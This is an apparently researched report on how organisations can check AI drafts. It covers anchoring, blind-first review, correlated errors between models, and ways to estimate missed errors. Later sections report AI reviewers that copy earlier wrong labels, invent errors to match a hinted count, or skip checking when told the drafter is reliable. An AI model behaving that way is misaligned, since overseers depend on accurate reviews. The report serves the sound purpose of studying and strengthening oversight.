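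A person's answer can also anchor the AI. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared the two orders in a trial where 70 US physicians worked through written cases with a customised GPT-4. In the blind-first group, physicians answered before seeing the AI's analysis, then pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. The AI was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering those answers. Even so, its list of diagnoses included all three of the physician's in 48% of the cases sampled, compared with 3% when it had not seen a physician's answers. An organisation can avoid this by running the AI on the case alone and storing the result until the person has answered.

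In one trial, physicians scored 82% when they answered before the AI and 85% when the AI answered first, a difference that chance could explain. Both groups beat the 75% that physicians scored without AI. The AI-first group scored about nine points higher than the physician-first group on the final diagnosis and next steps. But the AI alone scored nearly 90%, so following it was usually a good idea. The trial did not measure how many of the AI's errors the physicians caught.

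Recording a first answer added little time in these experiments. The radiologists averaged about 190 seconds per image in either order. The physicians took 57 seconds (about 9%) longer per case when they answered first, a difference that could be due to chance. It rose to 92 seconds when Everett and colleagues excluded six people who had not followed the instructions.

In both experiments, however, people had to reach a diagnosis whichever order they used. When the draft is a long report, much of its value is that it saves the reviewer from writing one, and a reviewer who writes a full report before seeing the draft loses that benefit. A quicker method would be to write down only the main conclusions before opening the draft. This protects those conclusions from anchoring but not the details, which the reviewer would still be checking in an existing text.

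### Do people then anchor on their own answer?

Reviewers who record their own answer before seeing the AI's might anchor on that answer instead. In a study by Fogliato and colleagues, radiologists who worked this way changed only about 5% of the diagnoses on which they had disagreed with the AI. The accuracy and agreement figures imply that the AI was right in roughly two-thirds of the remaining disagreements, so the radiologists would have been more accurate if they had deferred to it more often. When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion than radiologists who saw the AI's answer from the start.

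In *Testing for reviewer anchoring in peer review*, Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2024) tested whether reviewers stay anchored to their first scores. They asked 108 researchers to review an invented computer science paper whose main result was an animated graph showing a large improvement over earlier methods. Half of the reviewers, the experimental group, at first saw only a frozen frame in which the improvement looked tiny. After these reviewers had submitted their reviews, the experimenters blamed a technical fault, showed them the working graph and let them revise their scores.

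The frozen graph lowered the first scores. In randomly chosen pairs with one reviewer from each group, the reviewer who had seen the working graph from the start scored the paper's evaluation higher 64% of the time, counting ties as half. After the revisions, that figure was 49%, close to the 50% expected if the first scores had not affected the revised ones.

This is good evidence that people don't always stick to a first answer. But the trial made it easy for reviewers to change their minds, because the new evidence was clear and the mistake was not their fault. When an AI's reading differs from a radiologist's, the radiologist has only a second opinion to go on, and accepting it may mean admitting an oversight. The frozen graph also had only a moderate effect on scores, so the trial could have missed a small amount of anchoring.

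Reviewers would probably find it easier to change their answers if they saw evidence for the AI's answer as well as the answer. An organisation can also send disagreements to a third party, as in double keying, so that nobody has to rule on their own work. Agudo and colleagues recommend this for the same reason. The cost of using a third party depends on how often the reviewer and the AI disagree.

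### What a model can find after people have judged

The language-learning company Duolingo used a blind-first procedure to label sentences by who might plausibly say them, such as a child, a parent or a vegetarian. The labels help the app match its characters to lines. Annotators saw the model's labels only after making their own judgements because, according to *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026), earlier research had shown that such suggestions can anchor people.

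The model's labels revealed many that people had missed. Gao and colleagues compared the original human labels with a later set that annotators had redone and an expert had partly checked. When the original annotators applied a label, they were nearly always right, but they often applied it to only about half of the sentences that needed it. For example, people had not given the "vegetarian" label to an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!", but the model did.

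The "about half" figure is too pessimistic for the whole collection because the sample deliberately included about twice as many disagreements with the model as agreements. Duolingo had also since revised its labelling rules, so some of the omissions were correct under the old rules.

The project also doesn't show that blind-first review worked better than showing the model's labels immediately, since no group saw the labels from the start. A group that did might have caught the same omissions. Reviewers' own judgement matters more for finding the model's mistakes, and the model made many. For instance, it tended to label a speaker as a parent when the sentence only mentioned somebody's mother.

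Duolingo limited this careful work to a few thousand sentences and used what it learned to write better instructions for the model. Since July 2025 the model has done the routine labelling in about three hours, work that would take two weeks of annotators' time. Blind-first review can be practical if an organisation uses it to set the standard for a system rather than to check every item.

### Late reports, and reports for one reviewer

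An organisation with two reviewers can show the AI's work to only one of them. The economist Joshua Gans analyses this option for academic journals in *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review* (2026). He argues that when both reviewers read the same AI report, they may repeat its mistakes, investigate the same areas and miss what it missed. Giving the report to only one reviewer can combine the AI's help with an independent reading.

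Some invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose a reviewer without the report finds half of a paper's flaws. A reviewer with it finds 90% of the flaws it lists but only 20% of those it leaves out. If the reviewers work separately, the chance that at least one of them finds a flaw is:

| Who sees the report | Flaws the AI lists | Flaws the AI leaves out | All flaws, if the AI lists half |
|---|---|---|---|
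| Neither reviewer | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| One reviewer | 95% | 60% | 77.5% |
| Both reviewers | 99% | 36% | 67.5% |

Giving the AI's report to the second reviewer too helps only a little in catching the flaws it lists and makes the other flaws much more likely to be missed. With these numbers, giving it to both reviewers is best only if the AI lists more than about 86% of the flaws.

Withholding the report doesn't guarantee independence if reviewers already use AI tools that make similar errors. In that case, Gans finds that letting journals share a report can improve reviews if reviewers then rely less on those tools, although giving it to one reviewer may still be better than giving it to both.

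A journal could also hold the report back until both reviews are in. The report can't change what the reviewers have already written, but it can affect what they examine if they know in advance which issues it will cover. A reviewer who expects the AI to check the statistics may spend the time on the experimental design instead. This is a sensible division of labour if the AI checks statistics well, but otherwise the paper may be accepted without anyone having checked them properly. A journal could reduce this effect by not announcing what the report will cover, though regular reviewers would presumably learn what to expect.

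Gans's argument is theoretical, but he suggests a way to test it. Journals could randomly vary who receives the report and compare how much reviewers disagree under each policy, without needing to know how good each paper is.

According to *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026), the AI conference ICLR gave its 2025 reviewers AI feedback after they had submitted their reviews, and such feedback can make reviews clearer and better structured. But clearer reviews don't necessarily contain better judgements.

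Another form of partial disclosure is to show people an AI critique without a score. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* reports a small trial in which the four people who read the same critique of a paper gave that paper more similar ratings than its original reviewers had. But the researchers had chosen that paper partly because its reviewers disagreed so much, so almost any four new ratings would probably have been closer together. Unlike the original reviewers, the four new ones also had not seen the authors' reply.

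All four people in the trial found the task easier than ordinary reviewing, but only two consulted the paper, which is more worrying than the ratings. The other two rated the paper from the AI's critique alone, so they could not have noticed any flaw the critique left out.

### Buttons, warnings and training

Many review screens make it easier to accept a draft than to correct it. Agudo and colleagues modelled their screen on RisCanvi, a system that estimates whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials who agree with its estimate confirm it, but those who disagree have to choose another rating and get a different person to approve it. Officials reportedly disagree with the system 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it classes as high risk go on to reoffend.

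The extra work of disagreeing may be only part of the reason, since the system doesn't show officials that 18% figure. The prison service could make the effort of agreeing and disagreeing more equal by also sending a random sample of confirmed ratings for approval. Making corrections easier also has a drawback. In the emissions experiment, people who didn't have to supply the right value missed fewer errors but made more false corrections.

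Reviewers may also misunderstand their job. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports on workshops with 12 people who had graded work in computer science or psychology. Participants had 20 minutes to check 82 student answers that an AI had graded, or about 15 seconds per answer. Most of them started by grading every answer again and comparing their marks with the AI's. They found this frustrating and concluded that they couldn't check everything that way. One participant blamed the layout of the answers for a return to "old habits of grading exams".

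The participants' initial instinct to regrade everything was reasonable, because someone who checks an answer without working it out is more likely to accept a wrong mark. But regrading everything takes at least as long as grading without AI, and it isn't independent if the grader can see the AI's marks. The participants later preferred to concentrate on unusual answers, answers with full or no marks, and cases where an error could make a student fail. This saves time but leaves ordinary-looking errors uncorrected.

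Two of the four groups designed a screen with no "accept" button for individual answers, only a button to finish the whole task. One of them also let reviewers flag a bad mark without immediately working out a better one. Removing the "accept" button may discourage people from regrading everything, but it also lets them pass over a wrong mark without reading it. In the MIT study of grammar labels, by contrast, reviewers had to delete a symbol to accept each line, yet they still approved many of the parsers' errors. Faas and colleagues did not measure how many errors people caught, so the workshops can't show which design is better.

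Warnings are easy to add, but little evidence suggests they work. Jain and colleagues warned raters that the AI might mislead them, and the raters still followed its wrong verdicts. Buçinca and colleagues showed some workers a notice of the AI's confidence whenever it was unsure, and those workers did no better than workers who saw only the AI's suggestion. Neither experiment compared people who saw a general warning with people who didn't, so such a warning might still help a little.

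The evidence for training people about AI is equally weak because the trial with AI-trained physicians had no untrained group for comparison. Practice at the task itself looks more promising, since Jain and colleagues' unaided raters became considerably more accurate with experience. People who can do the work well alone need the draft less and are more likely to notice when it is wrong.

No one seems to have tested whether marking a draft as unfinished reduces anchoring. A label may not be enough, because workers in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment adopted most of GPT-4's suggestions even when the form described them as coming from AI. Leaving blank the parts the AI is unsure of would be a stronger measure, because the reviewer would have to fill them in without an anchor. This amounts to confidence routing within a single document, and it would not address errors that the AI makes confidently.

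### How the procedures compare

In this table, labour and delay are relative to having one person review a finished draft.

| Procedure | Independence | Labour | Delay | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double keying with arbitration | High, apart from shared errors | Two full answers, plus arbitration | Until both answers and any arbitration are done | Strong for typed data |
| Blind-first review | High for the first answer, variable for the last | One full answer, plus comparison | Up to about 15% in diagnosis, probably more for long reports | Moderate: less anchoring at first, but no consistent gain in final accuracy |
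| A wait, or a draft on request | Partial | Little extra | Seconds per item | Limited: one experiment with online workers |
| AI report for one of two reviewers | High for the other reviewer | A second reviewer, if there isn't one already | Little | Theory only |
| AI report after the review | High, unless reviewers anticipate it | A full review and a second look | Until the reviews are in | Mostly theory |
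| Evidence without a verdict | Partial | More time per item | Small | Moderate: helped beginners, but not after practice |
| Confidence routing | High for items people judge unaided, none for the rest | Only the doubtful items | Small | Mixed: depends on the task |
| AI critique without a score | Low | Less than a full review | None | Very weak: four ratings of one paper |
| Correction as easy as acceptance | Low | Little extra | None | Limited: fewer misses, more false corrections |
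| Warnings | Low | Almost none | None | Weak: people followed wrong advice despite them |
| Training about AI | Low | Hours per person | Before work starts | Weak: no untrained comparison group |
| Marking drafts as unfinished | Low | Almost none | None | Apparently untested |

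## Can a second AI serve as the independent check?

Double keying requires two full answers, and writing the second takes as much labour as the first. A second AI model can write the second answer for a few cents. One model would draft, another would answer the same question without seeing the draft, and a person would settle the disagreements. This works only if the two models seldom make the same mistake.

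The human arbitrator never sees an item on which the models agree, so if both make the same mistake on 2% of items, at least 2% will be wrong at the end, however good the arbitrator is. Suppose that, in the earlier calculation with two typists and 10,000 entries, 200 of each typist's 500 errors are identical and the other 300 are in entries the other typist got right. The program accepts the 200 shared errors and the arbitrator leaves 60 of the 600 disputed entries wrong, for a final error rate of 2.6%. A single reviewer who sees the first answer and misses half of its errors would leave slightly fewer entries wrong, 2.5%.

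Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a general formula for two models that judge whether claims are true. If the models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the share of false claims that both accept is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Suppose two models each accept 10% of false claims. If their errors are independent, both accept 1% of false claims, and the second model rejects 90% of those the first accepts. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both accept 3.7%, and the second model rejects only 63% of those the first accepts.

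### Twenty-seven programs for one missile system

Software engineers had the same hope for programs written by people. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority's output. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written separately fail independently.

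Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were not allowed to discuss the work with one another, and each version had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a trusted version.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23, including those six, were right on more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 that their individual failure rates would predict if the failures were independent. Eight programs failed together on two of the cases.

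Some students had made the same geometry mistake. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and these students forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson did not think the instructions were to blame. The shared mistakes they had examined so far all involved programs from both universities. Some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone. Testing may also remove the unusual mistakes first and leave the common ones.

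They limited their conclusion to this one application and did not claim that N-version programming never works. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with programs written by AI. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. At least two of these programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many had used the circle through three points where the task called for the smallest circle containing them. This mistake appeared in all three programming languages and among several companies' agents.

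Voting still helped, since a single program failed on 387 cases on average and a majority vote of three failed on 131. However, one very bad program failed on 10,469 cases, and without it the single-program average would have been about 173. Voting can overrule one bad program but can't correct a mistake that two of the three share.

### How often do language models make the same mistake?

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the one that most of 100 people chose. Each model was wrong on roughly a third of the pairs. All nine were wrong on the same 51 pairs. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

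Kohli calculates how many independent judges would carry as much information as the panel. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, the number is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*).

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best single member.

The nine models gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and about 29 of those answers were wrong. An office that sent only the disagreements to people would need 681 human judgements and would still accept about 29 errors. Some of these may be defensible readings, because the dataset contains many pairs on which people disagree.

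Models also tend to choose the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so someone who knew the law and checked every disagreement could have corrected nearly all the vote's errors, although there might have been many disagreements to check.

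More accurate models can be worse at catching each other's errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the more accurate two models were, the more often they gave the same answer when both were wrong. Suppose two models halve their error rates from 10% to 5% while the correlation between their errors rises from 0.3 to 0.5. Both are wrong on fewer items, 2.6% instead of 3.7%, but each model catches less than half of the other's errors, down from 63%.

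Recent models share errors on expert work too. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took experiment plans from published machine learning papers, planted one flaw in a copy of each, and asked models which version was sounder. To pass, a model had to choose correctly with the versions shown in either order. Three of the strongest models all failed on 290 of the 1,858 pairs. If their failures had been independent, they would have all failed on at most about 53. People then reviewed 79 of the pairs that all three models had failed, and in about a third of them did not accept the planted flaw as a clear fault. If that proportion held for all 290, about 190 pairs with real flaws would remain.

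A second model from another company helps less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues used simple classifiers to detect, from a model's internal activity, whether it treated a claim as true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. If the second model is less accurate, its extra errors can cancel the benefit of its independence.

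Using the same model twice is worse than using two different models. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write solutions to 224 programming problems. Voting among five solutions raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if the solutions had failed independently. When one model wrote all the solutions, voting achieved less than 30% of that gain.

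An organisation can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues ask both models about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If both models accept both claims, they share an error. The method can't detect cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, so its count of shared errors is only a minimum.

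### AI reviewers follow the first answer too

Many systems show the second model the first model's answer or score, so the check is not independent. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect on messages from a company's compliance system. An older model had sorted the messages into three categories, and people had supplied the correct labels. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then judged 222 messages that the older model had got wrong.

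| GPT-4.1's answer | Without the earlier label | With the earlier label |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 21.6% | 11.3% |
| The same wrong label | 65.8% | 81.5% |
| A different wrong label | 12.6% | 7.2% |

GPT-4.1 made 48 corrections when the earlier label was hidden and 25 when it was shown. But even with the label hidden, it gave the same wrong label for about two-thirds of the errors. Most of the errors it failed to correct were therefore ones it also made on its own, which hiding the label would not prevent.

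Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested messages that the older model had labelled correctly, showing GPT-4.1 a wrong label chosen at random. GPT-4.1 got 167 of these messages right without a label. When shown the wrong label, it switched to that label on 17 of them, or about 10%. In both tests, the added text also described the case as a revision, so the effect may not be due to the label alone.

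The problem isn't limited to GPT-4.1, though newer models might resist it better. In a separate experiment, eight models scored 20 texts from 0 to 5, sometimes after seeing a low "prior score" that the researchers had picked at random. Seven of the eight gave lower scores on average when they saw it. In a follow-up test on one text, an instruction to ignore the prior score did not reduce the effect. In the compliance task, a similar warning protected GPT-4.1's correct answers fairly well, but the model still corrected fewer of the older model's errors when it saw the earlier label.

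A hint about the number of errors can also distort a review. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, told models that short passages contained two more or two fewer errors than they did. Four GPT and Claude models shifted their counts by 82 to 94% of the difference between the two hints. When GPT-4o was told to expect six errors in a passage with four, it reported one real error and made up five. Two Gemini models barely reacted to the hints but reported too few errors whatever the hint.

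Lijo tested whether an AI reviewer checks less when it believes the drafter is reliable. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed short financial briefs, each with nine figures it could look up in company filings. Lijo had put a wrong figure in 30% of the briefs. When the reviewer knew this rate, it let none of the wrong figures through. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and nine of the twelve faulty briefs, or 22.5% of all the briefs, went out with a wrong figure.

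The reviewer corrected an error whenever it looked up a line that exposed one, so the draft's wrong figures did not themselves mislead it. Under its instructions, each lookup took three minutes and each missed error wasted ten hours, so a full check was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of briefs were wrong. Checking nothing was therefore a reasonable response to the false 3% figure. A warning to treat that figure as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 briefs, the reviewer noted that the figure was unverified and then checked nothing.

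These failures are easier to prevent in an AI than in a person because the operator decides what the reviewer sees and can leave out earlier labels, scores and claims about the drafter. In another of Lijo's tests, the same reviewer received no information about the drafter's error rate and checked every line of all 20 drafts. The test used one model and a simple task in which nine lookups could expose any error, so longer documents may be harder to check.

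### What other models can add

Several models together can find problems that one model misses, even when their errors are correlated. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to general-purpose models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93. Running the same model again found no additional errors, so the gain came from using different systems.

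Pooling works better here than voting because only one system has to flag a problem. A person can then check the relevant passage to decide whether the criticism is right. Pooling is also cheap, since the best model cost about $0.30 per paper.

All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. For example, Litvak had deleted one paper's statement that the researchers reported all their measures and exclusions. Without it, a reader should ask whether they had left out unfavourable results, but no system flagged this. If the systems had missed errors independently, together they would almost certainly have caught all 100 errors.

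Litvak did not count false alarms. The systems' reviews contained about 3,600 comments, or 360 per paper, including duplicates and possibly some that identified genuine faults in the original papers. Someone would have to read them, and a person who has dismissed 50 bad comments may dismiss a good one. The planted errors may also differ from the mistakes that AI makes in its own drafts, and another model might be more likely to share those mistakes.

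### An AI as one of two readers

Breast screening is the closest working example of using an AI as an independent check. *Effect of Benign Biopsy Findings on an Artificial Intelligence–Based Cancer Detector* describes the usual arrangement, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. If either flags it, a consensus discussion decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. An AI can replace one of the two radiologists while people still make the final decision.

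*The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* summarises Dembrower and colleagues' Swedish study of 58,344 screenings. One radiologist and an AI found 261 cancers, while two radiologists found 250. The true increase could be anywhere from zero to about 9%, so the AI appears to have replaced the second radiologist without reducing the number of cancers found. The MASAI trial also found more cancers with AI, but it tested radiologists reading with AI support, not an AI in place of the second radiologist.

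The result depends on how the panel treats cases that only the AI flagged. If the panel dismissed all of them, the programme would find no more cancers than one radiologist alone. The Swedish panel can't have done this, since the radiologist and the AI together found more cancers than two radiologists did.

The panel may still have discounted the AI's flags somewhat, but the totals can't show this. A screening programme could find out by comparing cases flagged only by the AI with cases flagged only by a radiologist. If the panel recalled fewer of the AI's cases but found cancer in a larger share of those it recalled, it would probably be dismissing the AI too readily.

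Showing the AI's output to the radiologist can have the opposite effect. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read 758 examinations, half of them from women with cancer. With AI, they flagged 78% of the cancers, down from 84% without it, and cleared 85% of the healthy women, up from 67%. If the radiologists and the AI had read the images separately, between them they would have flagged at least 84% of the cancers, but they would also have sent at least a third of the healthy women to the panel. The test set had far more cancers than ordinary screening, which seems to have made the radiologists flag more cases than usual.

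Giving the panel's job to an AI as well could save more work, but it could also miss more cancers. *Using deep learning to assist readers during the arbitration process* applied an AI to 2,257 examinations of women whom radiologists had recalled after double reading and arbitration. The AI would have prevented 30% of the false alarms but lowered the share of cancers detected from 96.7% to 91.1%. An AI that had already served as one of the two readers would be an even weaker arbitrator, because it would tend to repeat its own first reading.

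## How can an organisation measure what its reviewers miss?

If reviewers change 2% of an AI's answers, the AI may be wrong 2% of the time and the reviewers may be catching every error. But it may also be wrong 20% of the time while they catch a tenth of its errors, which would leave 18% of the answers wrong.

An organisation can't rely on reviewers' own assessments to measure what they miss. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes made errors without any visible failure. They were often highly confident when they missed these errors, and some saw evidence of an error but misread it.

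Missed errors also distort acceptance sampling, in which an office inspects part of a batch and accepts or rejects the whole batch based on the result. In an example from Harris, inspectors check 90 records and accept the batch if they find no more than seven errors. If 14% of the batch is wrong, the sample contains about 12.6 errors on average, and inspectors who catch every error pass the batch only 5.3% of the time. Inspectors who miss half the errors find about 6.3 on average and pass it 70.6% of the time.

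A larger sample doesn't solve this problem. Harris also describes a plan that samples 900 records and allows 45 errors. If 4% of the records in a batch are wrong, the batch passes 94% of the time. Inspectors who miss half of the errors would pass a batch with 8% wrong just as often, because it looks to them like 4%, while perfect inspectors would almost never pass it.

An office may not notice the problem when few records are wrong. In the plan with 90 records, the two kinds of inspector pass batches at nearly the same rate when 4% or fewer of the records are wrong.

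### Planting errors

A seeded error is a known error that someone places in the work to test whether reviewers catch it. If a team plants 100 errors and the reviewers catch 60, they missed 40% of the planted errors. If the reviewers also corrected 90 real errors and were equally good at finding those, the work contained about 150 real errors, and about 60 remain.

Census offices had a related tool called a master set, a collection of answers whose correct codes the office already knew. According to Lyberg, an office could use one to decide which coders needed more training, find badly defined categories, or notice during production that a coder's work was getting worse. Statistics Sweden built a master set for its 1970 census but found it most useful for teaching. A master set tests how well people code from scratch, so to test how well they review, an office would have to put wrong codes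 next to some of the answers.

In *Using Amazon Mechanical Turk to Transcribe Historical Handwritten Documents*, Lang and Rio-Ross (2011) describe planting errors in drafts to check proofreaders' work. They paid online workers about eight cents a page to transcribe a 72-page diary by the abolitionist Frederick Douglass, and ten cents a page to proofread the result. Before the proofreading, they inserted stray words such as "bark" and strings of letters such as "vxz". They accepted a page if the proofreader had removed these, and otherwise withheld payment and offered the page to someone else.

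Brumfield (2012) explains in *Quality Control for Crowdsourced Transcription* that this method assumes that someone who removed the planted errors also removed the others, or at least made an honest effort. It is more reasonable to assume the effort than the removal. A planted word such as "bark" stands out even to someone who never opens the image of the page, but a misreading such as "Cattrell" does not. Removing such an easy error can show that a person read the transcription, but not that they checked it against the image.

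Airports have used seeded errors on a much larger scale. Their software adds X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to images of passengers' bags and records whether the screener reports them. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items. Screeners who caught more of the seeded items were more likely to catch the real ones, so the seeds helped to identify the better screeners. But screeners caught 79% of the real items and a larger share of the seeded ones, so a miss rate based on the seeds would have been too low.

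The seeds also became less informative over time. By the later years, screeners were catching about 90% of them, because they had either improved or begun to recognise the images. With most scores near the top, screeners were harder to tell apart. In the first six months, 93 tests per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. In the last six months, it took 189 tests. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 if a score has consequences for the screener, such as compulsory retraining, and reaching that took 214 tests on average.

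Seeds can also change the behaviour they are meant to measure. People miss more errors when errors are rare, so if 1% of answers are wrong and a team plants errors in another 4%, its reviewers will probably miss a smaller share of errors than usual. Airports want their seeds to have this effect. But if a team plants errors for only one week, the miss rate it measures will be lower than the rate for the rest of the year.

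Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, point out that seeds measure only how well people detect the kinds of error planted. A test with wrong dates says little about missing warnings. They also advise counting false alarms, because a reviewer who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Their measure combines the two:

*d′* = *z*(share of errors caught) − *z*(share of correct answers flagged)

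Here *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 5% becomes −1.645. A reviewer who catches 50% of errors and flags 5% of correct answers has a *d′* of 1.645. A reviewer who catches 79% and flags 20% has the same *d′*. Both tell right answers from wrong ones equally well, but the second objects more readily. For the first reviewer, a test with 100 wrong and 100 correct answers gives *d′* with a standard error of about 0.25. Increasing the correct answers to 400 reduces the standard error to 0.16.

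If an AI decides which answers people see, an organisation that plants test errors only among those answers will not learn what the AI failed to pass on. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) therefore recommends measuring how reliably the whole process catches problems, including problems that AI monitors never send to a person.

### Answering a random sample again

An organisation can avoid the problem of unrealistic planted errors by measuring real ones. It takes a random sample of finished answers and has other people answer the same questions without seeing the AI draft or the finished answer. Any differences go to an arbitrator who doesn't know where either answer came from. The sample must include answers that the reviewers left unchanged, since those contain the errors they missed.

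Checking a sample of real answers takes more work than planting errors because most of the sampled answers are right. If a draft is wrong on 5% of items, a sample of 1,000 contains about 50 draft errors. If the reviewers missed 25 of those, their true miss rate could be from about 36% to 64%. Fifty planted errors would give an equally precise estimate with much less work, but only of the miss rate for planted errors.

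Blind re-answering, like double keying, can't reveal errors that both answers share. The measured miss rate is therefore likely to be somewhat too low, though probably less so than a rate based on planted errors that are easy to spot.

### Estimating the errors nobody found

For long reports and computer programs, which don't suit blind re-answering, two people can review the same draft separately and compare the errors they find. Suppose the first reviewer finds 40 errors, the second finds 30, and 20 of these are the same. The second reviewer found 20 of the first reviewer's 40, or half. If the second reviewer also found half of all the errors, there are 60 in total. Together the two found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50, so they would have missed ten.

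If one reviewer finds *a* errors, the other finds *b*, and both find *c* of the same errors, the estimated total is *ab*/*c*. The mathematician George Pólya suggested this formula for proofreaders in 1975, and *Cardinalities in proofreading* (Klazar, 2025) proved that it is usually close when there are many errors and the readers find them independently. Biologists count animals the same way, by marking the ones they catch and counting the marked ones in the next catch. The formula can be biased when the numbers are small. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) simulated code inspections by two people and recommended a corrected version, which gives 59.5 in this example.

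The formula assumes that every error is equally easy to find. Suppose the draft also contains 30 subtle errors that neither reviewer can see. The counts are still 40, 30 and 20, so the estimate is still 60, but the draft contains 90 errors and the reviewers have missed 40 of them. Two people who review the same AI draft may well miss the same errors, because the same plausible sentence can mislead them both.

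*When Does a Second Model Help* (Song, 2026) reports a test of AI reviewers in which two reviewers found 56 and 64 of 150 planted errors, with 35 in common. From those counts, the formula estimates a total of about 102 errors, 48 too few. Song could not confirm that all the records were unedited model output. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) tested several such methods on real inspections of software requirements. The estimates tended to be too low, and they were inaccurate with fewer than four inspectors.

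A high estimate of missed errors is therefore a good reason to review a document again, but a low one is weak evidence that the document has no errors left. The estimate can also be too high if the reviewers divide the work. If one checks the figures and the other checks the wording, they will find few of the same errors even if both are thorough.

### How many correct drafts are enough?

A team may want to stop reviewing some kinds of answer because the AI never seems to get them wrong. If the team checks about 3/*q* randomly chosen drafts and finds no errors, it can say with 95% confidence that the AI's error rate is below *q*. This is because, at an error rate of *q*, the chance that *n* drafts are all correct is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*q*. It takes about 60 drafts to show that the error rate is below 5%, 300 for 1% and 3,000 for 0.1%. In Lijo's example, where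 checking stops being worthwhile at an error rate of about 0.85%, the team would need 352 correct drafts in a row.

The rule assumes that the checkers catch every error in the sample. If they miss half the errors, the team needs about 6/*q* drafts. The team also has to fix the sample size in advance. If it finds one error in 300 drafts, it can only say that the error rate is below about 1.6%. It can't ignore that error and keep sampling until it gets 300 correct drafts in a row. A new model or a new kind of question requires a new sample.

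### A plan for 10,000 answers a week

Suppose a team of 20 people reviews 10,000 short AI answers a week. It could combine two of these methods:

- **Blind re-answering.** Each week, people answer 500 of the questions again without seeing the draft or the reviewed answer. The team picks 400 at random from the answers that reviewers left alone and 100 from those they changed. A third person settles any differences and also checks whether the original draft was right.
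- **Seeded errors.** The team adds 100 wrong answers to the reviewers' queues, modelled on real errors from earlier samples, and removes them before anything goes out. It leaves them out of all the other counts.

In one week, the reviewers change 345 answers and leave 9,655 alone. Of the 400 unchanged answers in the sample, 10 are wrong, which implies about 241 missed errors among all the unchanged answers. Of the 100 changed answers, 28 were right before the reviewer changed them, which implies about 97 false corrections. If the other changes all fixed an error, the reviewers caught about 248. They also missed 35 of the 100 seeds. The team would report:

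| Quantity | Estimate | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Answers changed | 3.5% | Exact count |
| Draft's error rate | 4.9% | 3.7–6.9% |
| Miss rate | 49% | 32–64% |
| False correction rate | 1.0% | 0.7–1.3% |
| Escape rate | 3.4% | 2.1–5.4% |
| Seeds missed | 35% | 26–45% |

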